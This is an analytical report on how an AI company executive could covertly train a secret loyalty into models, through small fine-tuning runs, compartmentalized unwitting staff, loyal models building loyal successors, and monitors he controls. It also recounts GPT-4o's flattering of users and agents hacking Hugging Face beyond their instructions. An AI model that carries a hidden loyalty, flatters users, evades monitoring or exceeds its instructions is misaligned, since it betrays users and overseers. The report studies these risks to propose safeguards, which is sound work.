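Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that until recently most developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. It illustrates this with figures of around $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it.

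This began to change around September 2024, when new reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models made extra post-training about as useful as extra pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would close in eight months. Epoch AI published these figures in September 2025, a year ago, and did not expect such growth to continue for much more than a year.

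The growth of reinforcement learning probably makes a covert change easier in one way and harder in another. A small fine-tuning run uses an even smaller share of the total computing power, so computing power is less of an obstacle. But a change made during fine-tuning then has to survive much more reinforcement learning before release. Hu and colleagues found little loss at that stage, but their models were tiny compared with commercial ones.

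A fine-tuning run can use a very small share of a large AI company's computing budget. Suppose a researcher runs 256 processors, the number Ai2 used to train its largest Tülu 3 model, for a full day. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, the 6,144 processor-hours would cost about $18,400. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development at about $9 billion in 2025, a figure it calls quite uncertain because it comes from press projections. The run would cost about 0.0002% of that, or what OpenAI would have spent in a little over a minute.

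A hundred such runs, to allow for failures and repeats, would cost about $1.8 million, or roughly two hours of OpenAI's spending. This is close to Epoch AI's illustrative figure for the whole post-training of GPT-4.5. A single run would probably pass as an ordinary experiment, but a hundred could use up a noticeable part of the researcher's team allocation, which is much smaller than the company's. Whether anybody asked about them would depend on the company's records.

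A broad loyalty could cost far more, because somebody would first have to find out how to produce one. If that took a thousand runs of the same size, they would cost about $18 million, or 0.2% of OpenAI's yearly figure. If it took reinforcement learning on the scale now used for reasoning models, the cost could approach that of an official training stage. The project would then also need tasks and scoring methods, which take time to build. A chief executive could approve the spending alone but would still need researchers to design the experiments and interpret the results.

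## How many people could contribute without knowing?

Most of the people who work on a model could contribute to a covert change without knowing it. If a company had about 110 people in post-training and two to eight of them knew the purpose, the other hundred or so would be unwitting contributors or bystanders. The executive's difficulty would be keeping them, and everyone outside post-training, unaware.

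### Fragments and orders

People working on a large pipeline see only parts of it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Nobody has time to read everyone else's work, so an employee who doesn't understand another team's file will usually assume that the other team does.

Employees also treat an order from above differently from a colleague's request. If an engineer asks a colleague to add an unexplained batch of examples, the colleague can reasonably ask who approved it. When the chief executive makes the request, the approval seems obvious. Chester Barnard, who ran an American telephone company, wrote in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that employees have a "zone of indifference", within which they accept orders without consciously questioning the authority behind them. He also held that the recipient of an order decides whether it has authority. An order that plainly served the executive's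 private interests would probably fall outside the zone.

Oversight is weaker when employees readily accept orders, because many internal checks rely on a senior person reviewing a junior one. A manager's review is a weak safeguard when the instruction came from the manager's own superior. Multi-party authorization, which requires at least two people to carry out a sensitive action, works better if it applies no matter who gave the order and if the second person has to read the training examples. It still fails if the second person approves the request because of who made it.

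### The Manhattan Project

The best-known large case of unwitting work is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It employed almost 130,000 people in June 1944, about two-thirds of them in construction. Its director, General Leslie Groves, relied on compartmentalization, dividing the work so that each person saw only his own part. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium, and many learned what the machines were for from the news about Hiroshima.

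In August 1945 *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people had known the full meaning of the Manhattan Project and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms, together less than 1% of the peak workforce. The guess is probably too low. The physicist Robert Serber told several dozen colleagues in April 1943 that the aim was a bomb, at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and the scientific staff there grew greatly afterward. Still, even 3,000 people would have been just over 2% of the peak workforce.

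The Manhattan Project kept its secret from the public fairly well. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, but most Americans first heard of the project when President Truman announced the bombing on August 6, 1945. It did much worse against Soviet intelligence, which received information about the bomb from two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and from a machinist there, David Greenglass. Compartmentalization kept the project's purpose from people who might have talked carelessly, but it could do little about scientists who had to understand the design to work on it.

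Fuchs confessed in 1950, but the public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s. A spy's employer does not want to publish what it receives, so this kind of leak may not reach the public for decades. Similarly, if an AI company employee told a rival or a foreign government about a secret loyalty, the public might not find out.

Compartmentalization was weakest at Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the problem as a whole. Groves disliked the practice but tolerated it. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled a group of soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing why. They had finished three problems in nine months. After he was allowed to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. The story may be exaggerated, but it suggests that keeping skilled people ignorant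 slows their work.

A company could not copy much of this. The government had wartime censorship, guarded towns and the power to prosecute. Its workers knew they were doing secret war work, and most of them presumably wanted it to succeed. Employees of an AI company can resign and join a competitor, and few would want to serve an executive's private goals.

### What compartmentalization costs an AI developer

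*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how an AI company could protect its research techniques from theft. It draws on the judgments of 20 experts and describes five levels of security. Compartmentalization begins at the second level, as an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Even this would be a real change from the open culture of many organisations.

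At the third level, each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software monitors what passes between compartments. The researchers expect employees to notice the constraints at this level. The two highest levels would probably change how the whole company operates. The top level includes physically separate facilities, a ban on remote work, limits on travel and possibly on-site living quarters. It could take years to prepare.

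An invented example shows how compartments make collaboration harder. Dr. Chen, a researcher who chooses training data, needs to know how that data affects the efficiency of another team's training recipe. With no compartments, she sends a message, and a colleague posts the whole recipe in a channel that dozens of employees can read. At the second level, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At the fifth level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her team on removable media under a two-person rule.

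Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the top level would be particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine findings from several areas. Their experts agreed that compartmentalization was fundamental to protecting research techniques, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity.

These barriers protect against thieves but would not restrain an executive who decides who may enter each compartment. They would also hide more from honest colleagues. A closed project stands out less in a company where codewords are common, so tighter security against foreign spies could make it harder for employees to notice what their own leaders are doing.

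Some of the measures would help the defender. The second level includes whistleblower protection, and the fourth includes compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, so a replacement may notice something the usual person has been doing. Internal AI tools could also undermine a compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show employees material they aren't authorized to see.

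### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once made a large change to a model's behaviour that nobody there intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25. The sycophantic new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

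OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. The changes in this update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The people who prepared the changes had contributed to a result that none of them foresaw, even though no organiser had misled them.

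OpenAI's review did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published specification for its models discourages it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

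After the release, users complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday OpenAI had realized that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday.

Ordinary review can therefore miss a marked shift in behaviour when no test looks for it, so a company's normal process may not find a covert change. The quick public reaction is more encouraging, but sycophancy was easy to see because it could appear in almost any conversation, while a narrow loyalty would appear in very few. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement on the episode, put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. If one in a million of them met the trigger in a given week, 500 people would see the behaviour, but they would have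 no reason to complain if all they saw was a sentence recommending a teapot museum.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. This would give an uneasy tester a better chance of stopping a covert change, although a senior executive might still overrule the tester.

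### Who can name whom

Dividing the work also limits how many accomplices each person can identify. Suppose seven people take part, an organiser and six helpers who deal only with the organiser. Each helper can identify two people, himself and the organiser, while the organiser can identify all seven. The average is (6 × 2 + 7)/7, or about 2.7 people per member. If everyone knows everyone, each member can identify seven.

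The division protects the helpers but not the organiser. A randomly chosen member has a two-in-seven chance of being able to name a particular helper, because only that helper and the organiser can do so. Every member of both groups can name the organiser. As helpers are added, the average number of people a member can identify stays below three, but the number who can name the organiser keeps growing.

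An unwitting contributor could report only that the executive assigned a task. This is weaker evidence than an accomplice's account, but it gives an investigator a lead. The executive could pass orders through an intermediary, but then one more person would know, and the orders would lose the authority of the executive's name.

In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (2009), Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers looked for the pattern of contacts that best balances secrecy against ease of communication. Their formulas appear in *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019). The secrecy score is the average share of the group that stays hidden when one member is exposed. The communication score is higher when messages pass through fewer people, and equals 1 when all members are in direct contact. The best pattern has the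 highest product of the two scores.

We first assume that every member is equally likely to be exposed and that exposing a member reveals all of that member's contacts. In a group of seven where six people each know only the organiser, the secrecy score is 30/49, or 0.61, meaning that an average of 2.7 of the seven are exposed. The communication score is 0.58, so the product of the two is 0.36. A group in which everyone knows everyone scores 1 for communication and 0 for secrecy, so its product is 0.

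The ranking can change if exposing one member reveals each of his contacts only some of the time. With seven people, the two patterns score the same when the chance of revealing each contact is one half. Below one half, the group in which everyone is in contact does better, because its easier communication outweighs the extra risk.

Lindelauf and colleagues also considered groups in which well-connected members are more likely to be exposed. This is closer to the executive's position, since he has the most contacts. The average number exposed in the seven-person group around an organiser rises from 2.7 to about 3.8, and the best patterns become rings and wheels with extra links between members.

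In all these formulas, losing the organiser harms the group no more than losing anyone else with the same contacts. They measure the whole group's safety, so they are a poor guide to the executive's own risk. They also assume that members differ only in their contacts, but in a company only some employees know the purpose.

An executive who told each helper as little as possible would also give them less reason to trust him or one another. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) analyses criminal organisations in which sharing information widely builds trust among members but leaves the organisation more vulnerable to the police. Depending on the balance between these two effects, the best arrangement can be either a hierarchy or a set of separate cells.

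### Where unwittingness breaks

The hardest part to do unwittingly is putting the pieces together and confirming that the model serves the executive, because nobody can test for a loyalty without knowing what it is. GPT-4o's sycophancy needed no such person, because nobody was trying to produce it. Members of real covert groups also tend to have more contact with each other as a job nears completion. The 2019 review describes a study that found this pattern in the cells that carried out attacks in South-East Asia and Madrid.

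Evaluation is another stage where the executive's plan could be discovered, because testers see how the finished model behaves. The GPT-4o testers had only a vague impression to report, but an unexplained preference for a named person would be easier to describe and harder for a manager to dismiss as a matter of taste.

Contributors also ask questions, often because they can't do the job well without the answers. Someone who writes training examples, for instance, needs to know what makes a response good. Telling him the truth adds him to the people who know about the loyalty. A lie may stop his questions for a time, but he can later compare it with the data's effects, and refusing to answer may make him more curious.

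An unwitting contributor can also work out the purpose long after finishing the work. Thousands of Manhattan Project workers learned what they had been making from the news in August 1945. Employees who handled the relevant data, including some who have since left the company, could likewise learn its purpose from a user's or an auditor's discovery. Engineers at Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher machine company secretly owned by American and West German intelligence, came to suspect the designs they worked on. Not everyone who works out the purpose will speak, but the executive cannot know in advance who will work it out, or when.

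## How far could AI assistants replace human accomplices?

If AI systems made a covert change, fewer people would know about it and fewer could work out its purpose afterwards. In 2026 these systems write most of the code at one leading company and lead a growing share of its research. They don't yet run that research alone, so an executive without technical skill would probably still need one technically skilled person.

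### Forethought's argument

Forethought makes the fullest case that an executive could manage with no accomplices at all. It imagines a company whose AI systems can do research and engineering as well as its staff can. The company replaces most of the staff for ordinary commercial reasons and trains the systems to follow its leaders' instructions. The chief executive then orders the systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. They do all the technical work, so no other person needs to know, and few employees are left overseeing development who might notice.

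The loyalty could then spread without further recruitment. Once one generation of internal models is secretly loyal, the executive can have it make its successors loyal too, until the company sells a loyal model to a government or an army. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty if their own AI tools were much weaker than the company's, or if the company withheld its training data and the model's internals.

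AI assistants could fully replace human accomplices only if they could do the whole job, they would obey the order, and nobody else read the executive's instructions to them. The loyalty would also have to survive each handover. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that the danger depended on AI far more capable than any that existed then.

A weaker version needs much less. Suppose the executive has one skilled helper, and AI does the work the helper's colleagues would otherwise have done. The plan may then have one human accomplice instead of four.

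### How much of the work AI does in 2026

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's code and because people didn't write all of the rest. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The broader estimate is more relevant here, since preparing a data set and starting a fine-tuning run mostly involve scripts.

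Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anjaly Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

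At level 4, the person making the request doesn't need to know how to do the task, which would suit an executive who has never started a training run. But somebody still has to judge whether the result is right.

Some of Anthropic's examples resemble the work a covert change would take. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description and access to the computers. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. In another case, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000.

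But people had chosen that problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Producing a broad loyalty would be harder because there is no ready-made score for it. Someone would first have to decide what counts as serving the executive well across thousands of different conversations.

OpenAI has a similar aim and says it is making strong progress towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's figures because it describes what the company hopes to build.

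The newest independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that scores on an index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express's summary, human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

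The fastest gains came from models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders who judge by the products on sale would underestimate an executive's options. Forethought had warned that a company's leaders might be able to hide how capable their internal systems were.

### What these figures leave out

Most of the figures measure speed or volume. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued that research may have sped up much less than coding. If coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, instant coding would at most double the pace of research.

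Staff estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence too. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR's own later assessment includes informal polls in which users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive.

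Other measures rely on Anthropic's models to judge one another's work. For example, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, but another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based its automation index on internal records, including Slack messages. Such records may be a poor guide to work that people do without discussing it.

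METR's access was much better, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

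None of these measures counts the people who still see the work. A company could develop models twice as fast with the same staff attending the same meetings. The 26% figure is also an average over many kinds of research and engineering, so it doesn't show whether Claude could do every step of changing a model's character, from the first training example to the final test. If one step still required a person, the executive would have to bring that person into the plan.

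### Fewer accomplices and fewer witnesses

AI assistants could already do several of the jobs counted in the starting estimate of two to eight participants. Language models wrote the 60,000 conversations in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiment, which might once have taken a team of writers. An assistant can also write the scripts, watch a run for faults and grade the model's answers. One researcher with good tools might do the work that two or three did before.

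Judgement is harder to replace. Someone has to decide whether the model is loyal enough, whether the loyalty has spread to the wrong people, and whether to stop or try again. Anthropic tested this kind of skill on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. An executive with no training in the field might not know whether he had chosen well or gone off course.

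With the tools of 2026, the low end of the estimate could therefore fall from two participants to one, or to none if the executive were a capable researcher with access to the training systems. In either case, the evaluators, red-teamers and approvers would still be in place, and any of them could notice something even though their cooperation isn't needed.

Even these witnesses may become less useful, because automation reduces the attention people pay to each other's work. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Retrospective testing showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's chat service. But it looks for bugs and security flaws, so it isn't designed to catch a training example that favours an executive.

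Employees also ask one another for help less often. One Anthropic employee said work used to depend on small favours, such as getting a colleague's script to run, and regretted that Claude had replaced many of them. Colleagues can also come across an odd file while doing such favours. Losing these casual witnesses may help an executive more than needing fewer accomplices does, and he would not have to plan it.

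### Passing a loyalty to the next model

The upper part of the starting estimate covers the people needed to renew a loyalty over several releases. If AI systems could renew it in each new model, the executive would not have to recruit those people.

AI assistants could replace human accomplices in two ways, with different risks for the executive. If the internal AI systems openly obey the company's leaders, he has to order the change again for every generation, and each order is another chance for someone to see it. If the systems are already secretly loyal to him, they look after his interests in the next model with a brief order or none, so a single successful change might be enough.

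The second way requires a broad loyalty. Training a model to mention a teapot museum in its travel advice doesn't teach it to build a loyal successor. To do that, the model would have to recognise that it was working on the next model, understand what the executive would want from that model, and do the technical work without leaving signs that other staff would notice. Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot scheme on someone's behalf across many situations. The handover also needs AI that does most of the research itself, so the automation figures matter even to people who worry only about loyalties.

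Errors could also build up from one model generation to the next. In one of Lamerton and Roger's models, the loyalty spread to politicians other than the intended one. If, for illustration, a loyalty had a 90% chance of passing intact to each new model, it would have about a 59% chance of surviving five handovers. Nobody has published a measured rate. A capable AI system might check for drift and correct it, as a human team would, but it would need a clear idea of the original aim. If the first loyalty was slightly wrong, later models might copy the mistake.

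The handover gives defenders a reason to check internal models as carefully as public ones, because a hidden loyalty in an internal research assistant could reach customers through the models it helps build. Forethought recommends that different human teams keep control of different stages of development even after AI can do all of it. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that people can later confirm that nobody has altered the weights.

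A company could also have another developer's model review its training data and code for signs of a secret loyalty to an executive. That model probably would not share the loyalty, whereas the company's own model might.

### Would the assistant refuse?

An AI system can refuse an order, as a person can, and its developer decides in advance which orders it should refuse. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge legitimacy partly by whether someone acts openly or by concealment, and a secret loyalty depends on concealment. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is attempting unauthorized training, it should withdraw its help and become passive.

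But an executive's order may not look unauthorized. The constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on oversight, and a chief executive usually seems to speak for them. Claude would have to distinguish a company decision from the chief executive's private wish, often with only a few files and a short request as evidence.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, is less direct about requests from the company itself. The versions published in 2025 allow models to pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and from legitimate instructions, and models may not adopt other goals for themselves, such as increasing OpenAI's revenue. A hidden loyalty to an executive would plainly break that rule. But the rule covers how a finished model should behave, and it is less clear how a model should respond when a researcher asks it to help train a different one.

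Forethought proposes a more specific rule, that AI systems should refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or bypass a developer's security. It warns that a general instruction to obey the law might not be enough, because inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

There is little evidence on whether models would refuse such an order from their own company's leaders. Language models did write Lamerton and Roger's conversations, so some available models will help with part of the work. But that was for a published research project, and the same models might respond differently to an executive. Forethought recommends that several independent groups test models in a wide range of situations, and that a designated team try, under realistic conditions, to insert a secret loyalty into the company's own models. If companies published the results, outsiders could judge how much of the check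 that reluctant employees once provided remained.

An AI system's refusal is also a weaker check than an employee's. An employee who refuses the executive can still reveal the request, but a model normally keeps no memory between conversations, so the only record of its refusal is the company's. Under the constitution, Claude should, for now, rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, and the Model Spec also excludes whistleblowing.

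Both companies have reasons for this. A model can misread a situation, people can give it false evidence, and a mistaken accusation could do serious harm. For the gravest cases, Forethought instead suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A possible compromise is an internal channel that lets a model report a suspicious request to several people, so that the executive isn't the only one who receives the report.

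### Models without refusals

Helpful-only models remove most of this check, but companies have good reasons to keep them. For example, a team testing how much a model could help someone build a weapon needs one that will answer. Anthropic's constitution covers only its main, generally available Claude models, so the rule about requests from Anthropic doesn't necessarily apply to an internal variant.

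In 2025 Forethought said that employees commonly had access to helpful-only models, which never refuse requests, and expected companies to restrict that access as the models became more dangerous. Tighter access would protect well against misuse by ordinary employees. But if the rules exempted senior people, the only users of these models might be those with the most power to misuse them.

Forethought suggests restricting helpful-only models to a service that logs their use, or requiring several people to approve access. A company could also avoid training such models, but technical staff routinely fine-tune models in their research, and fine-tuning can produce a model that no longer follows the developer's rules. Forethought regards this as an open research problem.

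The refusals of released models are a safeguard only if the company also controls its models that lack these refusals. An auditor who asked a company how its public model responds to an improper order would learn little about the version the executive uses.

### Watching the instructions

Banerjee argues that a plan carried out by AI is especially exposed in the message a person types to start it. Even if an AI system becomes too capable for people to follow what it does, the person giving the order still has to write in ordinary language and be specific enough to get the wanted result. A developer could therefore learn a great deal by monitoring what people ask AI systems to do, without having to understand everything the systems do in response.

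This is attractive because people write much less text than AI agents do. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked all their actions before they took effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the roughly one billion that Anthropic analysed that month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

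According to Mint, Anthropic built this system to catch dangerous behaviour by agents, including behaviour that develops gradually across several of them. An agent that carries out an executive's improper order is not misbehaving in that sense. Monitoring the orders would need a different test, based on who is asking, what the request would change in a model, and whether anyone else has approved it. Forethought suggests reviewing patterns of use together with the user's role, because a single conversation may look harmless.

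The main objection to monitoring is that the executive may control it. He may be able to exempt his own account, choose the staff who read the alerts, or decide what counts as suspicious. If the monitor is one of the company's own models and is already loyal to him, that loyalty could affect what it reports. Monitoring would also miss a helper who works without AI, and it offers fewer chances of detection once a loyal model needs no further orders.

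Banerjee's proposal is therefore much stronger if people outside the executive's control see the alerts and can read the instructions, which also depends on who keeps the logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Such evaluators could check whether the monitoring covers senior staff, if their access includes those accounts and the company can't end the arrangement when they ask.

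Agents can also act outside their instructions, so an executive who relied on them could have his plan exposed by accident. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions one such incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face.

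## What do mathematical models say about group size and exposure?

If AI assistants do most of the work, an executive might need one human accomplice where he once needed several. A smaller group should be less likely to leak, and a formula can estimate how much less. The best-known one is in David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Grimes wanted to know whether hundreds of thousands of people could have kept quiet about a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. He built the formula for very large groups, but it can also be applied to a handful of AI company employees. Most of the problems at that scale come from the numbers put into the formula, not the formula itself.

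### How the model works

The model starts with the leak rate, p, the chance that one person who knows the secret reveals it in a given year. Grimes assumes that a single leak exposes the secret, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders.

Each person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If N people know the secret and each behaves independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them talks in a year, called the hazard, is therefore:

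hazard = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small groups, the hazard is very close to N × p. Ten people who each have a leak rate of 1% have a combined hazard of 9.6%, slightly below 10% because in some years more than one of them would talk.

Grimes then treats the hazard as an average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks arrive at random, like cars at a traffic light. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of seeing no leak in t years is exp(−t × hazard), where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. The chance of exposure by year t is what remains:

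exposure = 1 − exp(−t × hazard)

With an annual hazard of 9.6%, the chance of exposure is about 9% after one year, 38% after five and 62% after ten, and it keeps rising towards 100% without reaching it.

Grimes used the lowest leak rate he could justify, about four in a million, and calculated that a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people NASA employed in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years. For the chance of exposure to stay below 5%, no more than 2,531 people could share a secret for five years, or 125 for a century. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon become untenable. A group of one executive and two to eight accomplices would be far below these limits.

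### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected internet users' data. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed it in 2013, after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government doctors observed African American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, exposed it in 1972, 25 years after Grimes thinks it became unethical. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed in 1998 after writing to his superiors about it for six years.

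For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. The formula gives one half when t × hazard equals 0.693, so the hazard is 0.693/t. Solving for p gives a lower bound:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.693/t)^(1/N)

For PRISM, with t at six years, the hazard is 11.6% a year. Grimes spread this over 30,000 people, the NSA's whole staff, and got a leak rate of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year, or about one in 250,000. For Tuskegee he used 6,700 people, the current number of officers in the Public Health Service, and got 4.20 × 10⁻⁶. For the FBI he used 500, a modern figure for its forensic staff, and got 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times the PRISM rate.

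He knew these head counts were too high. A larger N gives a lower p, which makes every conspiracy look more durable, and he wanted to show that large ones fail even on assumptions that favour them. That is a reasonable way to argue against a moon hoax but a poor way to estimate the risk to a small secret, because the same assumptions make the risk look negligible.

If ten people share a secret for two years, the chance of exposure is about 0.008% at the PRISM rate and about 0.5% at the FBI rate. An executive who believed either figure would have little reason to worry that his accomplices would expose him.

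The FBI figure is much higher if N counts only the people closest to the misconduct. A later review found that at least 26 of the FBI's 28 dedicated hair analysts had given misleading testimony. Using 28 people instead of 500 raises the leak rate to 0.44% a year, which gives the ten-person secret about an 8% chance of coming out within two years. Even 28 may be too many, since some analysts may have believed their misleading testimony.

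The same doubt applies to PRISM. Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes had counted everyone at the NSA, when only hundreds or even tens of people might have known. The dates are uncertain too. Grimes noted that the FBI laboratory opened in 1932, which would mean the secret lasted 66 years, although he thought this unrealistic. The Tuskegee study also began in 1932, so it lasted 40 years in all. The table gives the figures for the ten-person secret under these readings.

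| Case | People counted as knowing | Years | Leak rate per person per year | Ten people, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.008% |
| PRISM, if only 300 knew | 300 | 6 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.008% |
| Tuskegee, from its start | 6,700 | 40 | 0.0003% | 0.005% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| FBI forensics, from 1932 | 500 | 66 | 0.002% | 0.04% |
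| FBI hair analysts only | 28 | 6 | 0.44% | 8% |

The models' answers for the same secret differ by a factor of more than 1,000, mostly because of who is counted as knowing it.

A leak rate estimated from a single case is also uncertain, even when the head count is right. The 28 analysts worked for six years, or 168 person-years, before one exposure. By the usual 95% standard, that is compatible with a leak rate anywhere between about 0.015% and 2.2% per person per year. For ten people over two years, those rates imply a 0.3% to 36% chance of a leak. Rates measured from corporate frauds and cartels, whose secrets are more like an executive's, should be a better guide than any of Grimes's three cases.

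### When the group changes size

The original paper also covered groups that shrink as members die or leave. Grimes mistakenly put the current number of participants into a formula that assumes a constant number, so his calculated chance of exposure rose for some years and then fell. In one example, 5,000 people started with a secret, the group halved every ten years, and the calculated chance that the secret had come out peaked at 12% after 14 years.

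That is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. A commenter called nmrqip pointed this out on the journal's website three days after publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), comparing the result to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes thanked him for the observation. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) replaced t × hazard with the sum of the hazard over time:

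exposure = 1 − exp(−∫ hazard(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

With this change, the chance of exposure never falls. In the 5,000-person example, it rises to about 30% and levels off. Grimes's main conclusions didn't change, because they assumed groups of constant size. For ageing groups, he had written that the chance of exposure passes 5% at around 650 participants, and he revised this to about 1,328 participants within ten years.

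For an executive, the corrected formula would mostly raise the estimated chance of exposure, because the number of people who know would grow each time he replaced an accomplice. Suppose two people know at the start and one more learns each year, so that eight know after six years. At the hair analysts' rate of 0.44%, the chance of exposure by then is about 12%, compared with 5% if the same two people had stayed throughout. In both cases, the executive might have only two active accomplices at any time.

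### Why no group passes 63% in the first year

The corrected version still has a second fault. Its exposure formula uses a probability, which cannot exceed 1, as the hazard rate, which should have no upper limit. The calculated chance of exposure within one year therefore cannot exceed 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. Even if all eight billion people on Earth knew something, the formula would give it a 37% chance of staying secret for a year.

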